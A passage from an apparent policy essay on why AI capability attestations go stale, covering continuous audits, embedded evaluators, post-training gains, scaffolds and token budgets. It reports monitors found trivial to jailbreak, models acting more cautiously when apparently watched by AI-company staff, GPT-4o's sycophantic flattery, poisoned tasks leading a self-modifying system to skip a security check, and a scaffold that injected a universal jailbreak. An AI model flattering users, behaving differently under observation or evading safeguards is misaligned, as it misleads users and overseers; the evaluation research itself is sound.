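METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) said in May that the second round would begin in a few months. In early December it was still not publicly clear whether that round had begun. METR's website listed Amazon alongside the four original companies as a partner in pilot risk assessments, but described those partnerships as past work. A relying party can't treat the first report as part of a continuing assessment until METR commits to a date for the next one.

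### Automated audits and evaluators inside companies

A European standards body, ETSI, has published a specification for automating much of this work. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, explains how the specification, TS 104 008 from January 2026, works:

1. The organization collects every requirement that the system has to meet.
2. It turns these into measurements and thresholds that software can check.
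3. The software repeatedly gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds, updates the system's status and follows up on problems.

The provider can assess itself, or an independent body can review the results and issue an attestation. An accredited certifier can also use the evidence to maintain a "living certificate", which it renews or revokes as new results arrive.

For the laboratory model, the software could run the troubleshooting questions after every update and send the score to the evaluator. If an update raised the score above the 60 percent threshold, the evaluator would find out the day the developer installed it. But each run would expose the same secret questions to the developer. *Version Drift* recommends combining a fixed set of questions, which makes results comparable over time, with a changing set. For a capability test, the evaluator should withhold the changing set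 from the developer until each test begins.

Software can check only what someone has programmed it to measure, so others want to put people inside the companies. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators at frontier developers to verify that the developers were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have similar access to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about what would make such an arrangement credible. They asked for several evaluation organizations in each company, with the same access as its highly privileged employees. They also wanted the evaluators to be protected from retaliation, to have no other significant business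 with the company, and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. Under their conditions, the company could redact the evaluators' reports only for limited reasons and for a limited time.

An evaluator inside the company can find things that no test of its public service would reveal. David Rein, a METR researcher who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, found computing jobs that the monitoring did not cover and monitors that were trivial to jailbreak, according to 80,000 Hours. Such an evaluator could also see an update before release and ask the engineers what it was for.

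### Asking whether an attestation is still good

Closer monitoring helps relying parties only if they hear about the results. Website security certificates have posed a similar problem for decades. Each certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a site. If someone steals the key, the authority has to withdraw the certificate before it expires.

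Certificate authorities can publish lists of revoked certificates. They can also use the Online Certificate Status Protocol, which lets a browser check a single certificate. The authority's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", with the time at which the answer was correct and usually the time by which a newer one will be available.

An evaluator could run the same kind of service for attestations. A hospital or insurer would send the attestation's number and the version of the model it was using, and would learn whether the evaluator had voided, suspended or limited the attestation. The longest time that a relying party could go on trusting an outdated status would be:

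> time to detect the change + time to decide what it means + time until the answer expires

With a daily check for changes, three days for a decision and answers that stay valid for a week, this comes to 11 days. If the evaluator could detect changes only through a monthly test, the total would be about 40 days. Both are far shorter than the six months METR allowed for its forecast.

Ongoing checks can also fail, as they have on the web. When a browser asked a certificate authority whether a certificate was still valid and got no answer, it commonly accepted the certificate, because otherwise a broken server at the authority would have cut people off from working sites. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore use a revoked certificate by blocking the query. Partly for such reasons, the industry now relies more on short validity periods. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate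 authority, closed its query service in 2025 in favor of published lists, and browser makers and authorities have agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

If a status check on a dangerous capability claim gets no answer, the relying party should treat the claim as suspended. It should also check when someone last examined the model, because an evaluator who has not heard about an update will keep answering "good", just as a certificate authority will if it has not heard about a stolen key.

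### Cost, access and independence

Continuous assessment is expensive. Repeating an AAL-1 audit every month would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year at the paper's prices, as much as the ongoing audits at the top two levels. Supporters can reply that most checks would be far cheaper. Hourly tracking of log probabilities, for example, costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to investigate more fully. The shortage of people is harder to solve. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants an audit team to match the development team role for role. Few evaluators could supply one such team, let alone one for every frontier developer.

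An evaluator who needs continuing access also depends more on the company's goodwill than one who visits once. METR disclosed that companies could leave its pilot silently at any time before they approved the release of their information, and that it pushed back on redactions only when it considered them important enough. It also sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. But METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final public report, an arrangement METR considered better than earlier ones. A silent exit is particularly bad for an ongoing attestation, because relying parties would assume that nothing had changed. The attestation should lapse automatically if the evaluator loses access.

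Working inside a company could make an evaluator reluctant to criticize it. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff, and that law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact sensitive information, although Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavorable.

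There is some evidence that evaluators who work closely with a company can still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had given METR private material for the review, and METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But one critical review is not enough to establish how often evaluators soften their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposals for secure funding and several evaluators per company would protect against this better than relying on individual evaluators' courage.

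The models may also behave differently when an evaluator is present. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they appeared to be talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who works through an employee account might see different behavior than an outside user would, so testing through both kinds of account would be sensible.

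### Why the first assessment still matters

Brown, who runs an AI audit firm, agrees that a single audit goes out of date but argues that continuous assessment can't replace it. Someone also has to check the monitoring software, because its thresholds may be badly chosen or its measurements may have little to do with the danger. Brown notes that the ETSI specification itself requires a formal review before the automatic checks begin, and another after significant changes. Brown's firm sells such reviews, but the argument is sound. If nobody has established that a score below 60 percent on the troubleshooting questions indicates a lack of laboratory skill, running those questions every day adds no evidence that the model lacks that skill.

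A change detector has the same limitation. It can show that today's model matches the reference sample, but if the original evaluators missed a dangerous ability, a model that matches perfectly still has it. The first assessment has to cover more than the later ones. For the laboratory model, evaluators would need to try several elicitation methods, test with and without tools, and compare the results with people's performance. After that, they could use a smaller set of questions to look for differences.

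Supporters of continuous assessment can accept all this and still want the later checks. But they would have to accept that dated statements are still necessary, because every status update depends on an earlier test and has a date of its own. They would also have to keep changing the tests. If the model stays the same and the software repeats last year's prompts, the score will stay at about 52 percent even after users have found a way to get 65 percent. To detect that improvement, evaluators have to retest the unchanged model with the best current methods.

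## How much further training can add to a tested model

A developer can keep training a hosted model after the evaluator has signed the attestation. Supporters of the material-change rule expect most rounds of training to add little dangerous ability and a quick check to catch the exceptions. Supporters of the strict rule doubt both claims. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how much ability further training adds, but much less on whether quick checks detect those gains.

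### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten points on a knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted both into a common unit. They asked how much more computation the original training run would have needed to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p, and the same model with some enhancement scores p*. If a model without the enhancement would need computation C′ to reach p*, then:

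> compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

They took their figures from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Some were prompts or scaffolds that left the weights alone. These four involved further training:

| Further training | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost, as a share of original training |
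|---|---|---|
| Learning from people's demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some language benchmarks, none on many others | 0.3% |
| Carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 in mathematics | 10% |
| Explanations written by a larger model (Orca) | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22 in coding | 0.04% |

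These numbers describe models from 2023 and earlier, and the unit inflates some of them. If extra training compute barely improves a score, the gain from any method that does improve it will look enormous. One simple fit gave Minerva, combined with a voting method, a gain of 1.2 million in mathematics, a figure Davidson and colleagues did not believe. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best.

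The unit still shows how a compute trigger can fail. Suppose the laboratory model that scored 52 percent against a threshold of 60 took 10²⁵ operations to train, and that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on these questions. The developer fine-tunes the model on laboratory protocols, using 1 percent of the original training compute, for a compute-equivalent gain of five. The score rises by 20 × log₁₀(5), or about 14 points, to 66 percent, which is above the threshold.

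Total computation has risen from 10²⁵ to 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, too little to set off a trigger that counts only computation. Effective compute, which also counts better methods, has risen 5.05 times, enough to set off a fourfold trigger without any new large training run. But the developer can find out that fine-tuning multiplied effective compute by five only by testing the skill, and the trigger was supposed to prompt that test.

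### Gains before and after release

Most of these comparisons start from a raw or lightly trained model, whereas evaluators usually test one that has already had a lot of post-training. METR (2024) measured the two stages separately on GPT-4. Its 195 tasks, none of them used to develop the agents, included repairing a faulty server, solving programming puzzles and answering difficult science questions.

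With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5 percent of the time and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30 percent of the time. METR got a comparable improvement by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried to improve the released model's performance by rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

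METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has competently trained it to act as an agent. This was the best early evidence that later gains are small. However, METR never had the weights and could fine-tune only through the service OpenAI offers its customers. Its tasks also did not focus on dangerous skills, where OpenAI might have left more room for improvement. Even eight points can matter a great deal, because that is the laboratory model's entire margin.

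### Reinforcement learning on a fixed base

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Developers began using far more of it in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training behind OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, improved results on a set of PhD-level science questions about as much as a ninefold increase in compute would have. Other comparisons centered on the equivalent of about a tenfold increase, though the added training probably used less than 20 percent more training compute. In Anthropic's models, about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Around 10 percent of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which pairs of models shared a base model.

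A developer may be able to forecast such gains. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to the early part of a training run and extends it:

> gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the computation spent so far and C_mid is the amount that produces half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. If the laboratory model started at 52 with a ceiling of 70 and B equal to 1, it would have gained less than four points a quarter of the way to C_mid. At C_mid it would score 61, which is over the threshold. In the paper's experiments the early curve closely matched the final result, so an evaluator could in principle predict when the model would cross the threshold. But the curve holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, and different methods have different ceilings. Someone would also have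 to measure the dangerous skill itself during the run, since a curve for programming may have a different shape.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports scores for two models before and after a single training run each. Pro, the larger model, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, after a run that cost $2.6 million. Flash, the smaller one, rose from 48.7 to 65.7 percent after a run that cost $0.9 million. In a related experiment, the improvement carried over to three scaffolds that the model had not trained with, where average success rose from about 50 to 66 percent.

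This took only a small share of the computation. Over the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts, Pro trained on roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens (words or word fragments), about a third of one percent of the 30 trillion in its initial training. Generating and grading the attempts took somewhat more computation than the training itself, which would bring the total to around one percent if a token takes about the same computation to process in both stages. That is too little to set off a compute trigger in any company policy or law.

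Cybersecurity tasks made up only 4 percent of the training mix, and scores on Xiaomi's own cyber benchmark rose during the reinforcement learning run. The finished Pro model scored 47.9 on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack, compared with 16.6 for the previous generation, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Reinforcement learning may explain only part of that increase, because Xiaomi also trained the model in other ways before and after the run. The run also did not start from a finished product of the kind an evaluator would normally attest.

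OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is closer to that case. In June 2026, according to the news site The Executive Brief, OpenAI reported that an updated version succeeded on 39.5 percent of the attack-writing tasks in ExploitGym, against 25.95 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5, while keeping the same general ability. Some of the difference may come from fewer refusals. But if the description is right, a reviewer who checked only general ability would have missed the difference.

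If an evaluator bases the margin for gains from further training on last year's updates, that margin may be too small for the model's successor. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with better initial training reach higher scores with the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models trained on more data improve faster.

Some gains need no further training. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) merged the weights of two saved versions from the same finished run, one accurate and one that gave shorter answers. The merged model outperformed every version the run produced, without using more compute per question. A rule triggered by "further training" would miss this change, but comparing hashes would detect it.

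The evidence no longer supports assuming that gains after initial training are small. METR's eight-point gain came from an outside team with limited access, while developers now get about twice as much from a single run. Most routine updates may still add nothing dangerous, but nobody has published the records needed to check this.

### When two sets of tests disagree

If large gains are possible, the material-change view depends on detecting them with little effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the programming model for which METR made its six-month forecast, is a discouraging case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Irregular, an outside security company, found the model's offensive cyber abilities similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker, while OpenAI's own tests suggested they were stronger.

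| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, easy challenges solved | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Irregular, medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Irregular, hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| OpenAI, simulated network attacks tried on both models | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenAI, capture-the-flag challenges | 27% | 76% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system to find hidden text.

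One likely reason for the disagreement is compaction, a feature that lets the model keep working after it fills its context window. OpenAI allowed up to ten windows and attributes much of the improvement to this. Irregular had the necessary software but too little time to experiment with it. However, METR found no significant difference from compaction in its tests, and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found only a slight and inconsistent improvement.

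OpenAI's scoring can also turn a modest gain in reliability into many new passes, because a simulated attack counts as a pass if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has a 28 percent chance of passing, and one that succeeds on 10 percent has an 81 percent chance. But this doesn't explain why Irregular's count of solved challenges fell from 29 to 26. The review *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* called it bizarre that OpenAI published Irregular's result without comment.

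The model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in both sets of tests, so the verdict didn't change, but the margin shrank. A relying party who saw only Irregular's results would have thought the margin was unchanged. METR's general measure would also have been reassuring, since the model's time horizon was only 18 percent longer than GPT-5's. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended making sure that outside testers can draw out the model's full ability.

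Three months later, OpenAI's own tests gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no material change from GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges, and a rise from 87 to 90 percent on a set of known software flaws. On the simulated network attacks, however, the new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. It met the criteria on all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. If the company had used only capture-the-flag as a quick check, it would have called the update immaterial.

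Even the network test is small. The new model passed five scenarios that the old one had failed, and failed one that the old one had passed. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time. A real gain is much more likely given OpenAI's reading of the attempts. In one scenario, earlier models had needed someone to give them the memory addresses for an attack, and GPT-5.3-Codex found a way in without that help.

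### General benchmarks as a warning

The easiest check uses general benchmarks, which developers already run on every version. Scores on different benchmarks tend to move together, which is the argument for relying on them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which pairs of benchmarks had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in one benchmark's scores that another accounts for, or 31 and 53 percent.

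Dangerous skills can vary a lot among models that look alike on general tests. Xiaomi compared its models with three American ones:

| Model | DeepSWE (programming) | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 67.9 | 25.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 28.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 71.9 | 47.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0 | 78.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 22.1 |

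Flash is four points behind Pro at programming but has only about half Pro's score on ExploitBench and a third on ExploitGym. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, one benchmark's correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.85 across nine models but only 0.16 across twenty.

A correlation between models also doesn't show whether a change in the general score goes with a change in the dangerous-capability score within a single model, which is what a reviewer of updates needs to know. Large models beat small ones at almost everything, which raises the correlation between models. The correlation within a single model could still be weak.

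In the earlier example of twelve updates a year, testing four thoroughly was better than testing all twelve briefly if the four included the dangerous one more than 56 percent of the time. If gains follow a bell curve and the evaluator picks the four updates with the largest gains on the quick check, a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the two kinds of gain is enough to reach that threshold. That is a low bar, which favors selective testing. But even at a correlation of 0.73, the evaluator would leave the dangerous update out of the four about one time in six, which is a high failure rate for a signed statement about weapons.

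*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written biology tests may not predict success in a laboratory, and that a model can solve some tasks about genetic sequences from simple statistics such as their length. A quick check in the right subject is still better than a general one. Stelling and colleagues quote a company framework that starts with public benchmarks in biology and cybersecurity, then moves to in-depth tests. Such screening would probably have caught the fine-tuning on laboratory protocols in the example above.

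### The GPT-4o update

Checks can also miss a change because nobody wrote a test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said its pre-release evaluations had generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it, but it had no specific test for sycophancy. A new training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse, since people can favor agreeable answers.

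Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests over the testers' judgment. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update changed how the model behaved, but that is not evidence that it gained any dangerous ability. An attestation that the model could not help someone grow a pathogen might still have been valid afterwards. A claim about safeguards is more likely to have become invalid, because a model that is too eager to please may also refuse less. General benchmarks are little help in detecting this kind of change. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general rating.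 Tests of hazardous knowledge may not help much either. Across the twelve models in *FUSE* (2026), results on these tests were only weakly to moderately related to how well a model resisted harmful requests, and the sample was too small to establish even that.

### Models that keep learning

So far the developer has trained the model in separate rounds, each producing a version that someone could test, but a model that learns continually has no such versions. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and over six months it gets better at exploiting them. Nobody decides to add this skill, and there is no release at which someone could check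 for it.

In the below-threshold claim, M would then refer to a model that existed only at the moment of the test. A chatbot that looks up notes from earlier conversations is different, because its weights stay fixed and the developer can delete a harmful note. But stored notes can still change what a system does. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that rewrites its own instructions. Tampered practice tasks led the system to add an instruction to skip a web security check. Later versions kept the instruction and continued to write insecure code, even after further practice on clean tasks.

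The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, re-evaluating it automatically if it passes that limit, and keeping logs of what it has learned. The limit would have to apply to test scores rather than to how far the weights have moved, because Yang and colleagues found that their merged models' gains depended on the structure of the weight change as well as its size.

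Testing the live model would also let it learn from the test. A developer could instead save a frozen copy each week for the evaluator, and the attestation would cover those copies. If each test took three weeks, the live model would be three to four weeks ahead of the newest attested copy. In January 2026 the Oxford essay described continual learning at scale as still fairly far off for frontier models, so there may be time to agree on such an arrangement before anyone needs it.

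### A test of the quick checks

Thoroughly testing updates that a quick check has cleared could settle the dispute over ordinary updates. At present, an update that passes the check gets no thorough test, so nobody finds out when the check was wrong. Developers could give evaluators a random sample of cleared updates and the version before each. The evaluators would run the full dangerous-capability test on both versions, using their best elicitation, and count how often the gain was larger than the margin.

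If the evaluators found no such gain in 60 cleared updates, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in twenty cleared updates hides a large gain. Five companies with monthly updates would produce 60 in a year. But if each cleared update had a 5 percent chance of hiding a large gain, a developer that shipped twelve a year would have a 46 percent chance of shipping at least one that did. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, which would put the yearly chance below about 11 percent, the evaluators would need 300 cleared updates without a miss. Two or three misses among the first 60 would show that, for that skill, a cleared update still needs a full test.

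## What new tools, scaffolds and elicitation methods draw from unchanged weights

Matching hashes can confirm that nobody has retrained a model, but the model may still be able to do more than it did when it was tested. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of buffer overflows, a type of memory bug. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, then built a scaffold that gave models a human researcher's tools, such as a debugger. With it, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, as Barnett and Thiergart recount in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). An attestation that GPT-4 Turbo scored below 50 percent on these tests would have become invalid without any change to the weights.

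The first score was a very poor guide to what GPT-4 Turbo could do on the benchmark, but that does not mean the model had been capable of dangerous hacking all along. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact on security work.

Sometimes the developer causes the gain by adding a tool, memory or a longer context window to its product, a change it can report and usually reverse. In other cases, as with the Project Zero scaffold, outsiders find a better way to use the existing model.

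*Model evaluation for extreme risks* pointed out in 2023 that a model might use other, later models as tools. Suppose a laboratory model that scored 52 percent, against a threshold of 60, can now send hard questions to a newer model that scores 90. The old attestation may still hold for the first model working alone, but it is no evidence about what the two models can do together.

### Letting the model work longer

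The simplest way to get more from a model is to give it a larger token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. A model could summarize its earlier work when its context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, it received each answer's score.

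The researchers compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with larger ones. Dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget gives a common rate:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
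| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little headroom beyond typical budgets. This is fair for SWE-Bench Pro but less well supported for TerminalBench, where the budget grew by only about a third and all six models were still improving when it ran out. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

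These scores count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would gain less from the extra answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it wasn't.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. A model advising on a failed cell culture can't see whether the next one grows, so the laboratory claim is probably less sensitive to budget than a claim about hacking. The nine-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that a larger budget could still affect the laboratory claim.

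The evidence is strongest for hacking. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute and the security company Irregular ran models on their private tests with unusually large token budgets. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

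AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. Results became more mixed as AISI tested newer models. On a 32-step range called The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off, apparently because the range was too hard for it, while the much stronger Mythos Preview had leveled off after completing most of the steps.

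AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded every model as failing, including those that could finish with more tokens.

Small token budgets cut off long tasks first, because the computation a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. For the best current models on AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated, at the smaller budget, that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out, so the larger budget lengthened the time horizon by about as much as 13 months of new models.

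Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. Over the past year, the trend has been about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who set the end date from the low-budget trend would therefore let the attestation run about 60 percent too long for users with the larger budget.

AISI keeps the small budget in some of its work because, without the cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. The cap makes models comparable, which helps people track progress, but results under the cap are a poor basis for claims about what a model cannot do.

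On software tasks, however, METR found only a modest benefit from budgets above 5 million tokens per attempt. The test allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million, METR's highest budget up to then. The effect of a larger budget evidently depends on the skill, so an evaluator has to measure it for the skill the claim covers.

### Changing the scaffold

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did clearly better on the company's cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction. Testers who left compaction out would have underestimated the model.

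METR got the opposite result with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and under an hour with Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold. A simple scaffold with compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own. The comparison was preliminary because METR could not run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR suspected that Codex suited a different way of working, and METR had spent far longer refining its own scaffold than the one with compaction.

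The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and tasks. Together they show that evaluators can't test a model only in the developer's product and assume that this brings out its best performance. OpenAI now asks evaluators of its models to treat Codex as "a common floor" and run at least one baseline with it. On METR's evidence, results with Codex are only a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

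METR's result offers little reassurance about untested scaffolds, because a model that scores poorly with Codex could still score higher with another scaffold. METR thought a better scaffold was possible but unlikely to change its conclusions.

Two scaffolds that produce the same score may bring out different abilities. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1 percent) with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The model must therefore have solved six tasks with each scaffold that it failed with the other. A user who could try both and recognize a success would have solved 38 of 39, or 97 percent. If an attestation had required a score below 90 percent, the model would have met that condition with either scaffold alone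 but not with the two combined.

*ReCreate* (2026) found a similar pattern in software repair, using five scaffolds around one model. The best scaffold solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by every scaffold. The paper attributes the 37 extra issues to the limits of human-designed scaffolds. Some of them probably came from luck, because five attempts give more chances to solve an issue than one. A fairer comparison would also have run the best scaffold five times. The distinction matters little for an attestation, because an attacker can both retry and switch scaffolds.

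Better models may depend less on the software around them. Barnett and Thiergart considered this possible but very uncertain in 2024, and DeepSeek has reported some evidence for it. DeepSeek tested one version of its model on programming tasks in eight scaffold configurations and found the model robust, which it links to the variety of tools and formats in its training data.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared five models with three scaffolds on questions that require tools and several steps of work, using a design he fixed in advance. He predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but he found no such general rule. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. Models from Google and OpenAI did not show the same advantage from a multi-agent scaffold, so an evaluator can't apply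 an allowance for scaffolding based on one developer's models to another's.

### What scaffolds do to measured safety

Scaffolds can also affect claims about behavior and safeguards. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and appropriate refusal. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses in total.

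Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. One let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticize the first answer. The third, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers.

Much of that fall may come from a change in the test. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies treated it as an open question. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical items, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

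The effect also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A relying party therefore can't assume from a small average effect that an attestation made under one scaffold holds under another.

The study has little direct bearing on whether a model is below a dangerous capability threshold, because none of its tests measured such a capability and its scaffolds had no web search or other external tools. It bears more directly on safeguard claims, because a bare model's score is weak evidence about the same model inside a product that rewrites the questions. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, but the map-reduce effect remained when that model was left out.

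Outsiders can also build scaffolds to attack safeguards. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, then used Codex to build a custom scaffold that inserted the jailbreak into each request and kept it in place over long conversations. An attestation that GPT-5.5's safeguards resisted simple prompts might still have been valid after this, but one that they resisted expert attackers would not.

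### Re-testing old models

The direct way to find out how quickly attestations go out of date is to retest an old model with current methods. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, looks like such a retest. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after adding tasks and moving from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. The estimates rose by 55 percent for GPT-5, 29 percent for o3 and 18 percent for Claude Opus 4, but fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4.

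The falls are a clue that something other than elicitation had changed. A better method can reveal new abilities, but it can't remove ones that a model has already shown. METR put the shifts down mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It also ran some models on the old tasks with the new software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
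|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 320 minutes |

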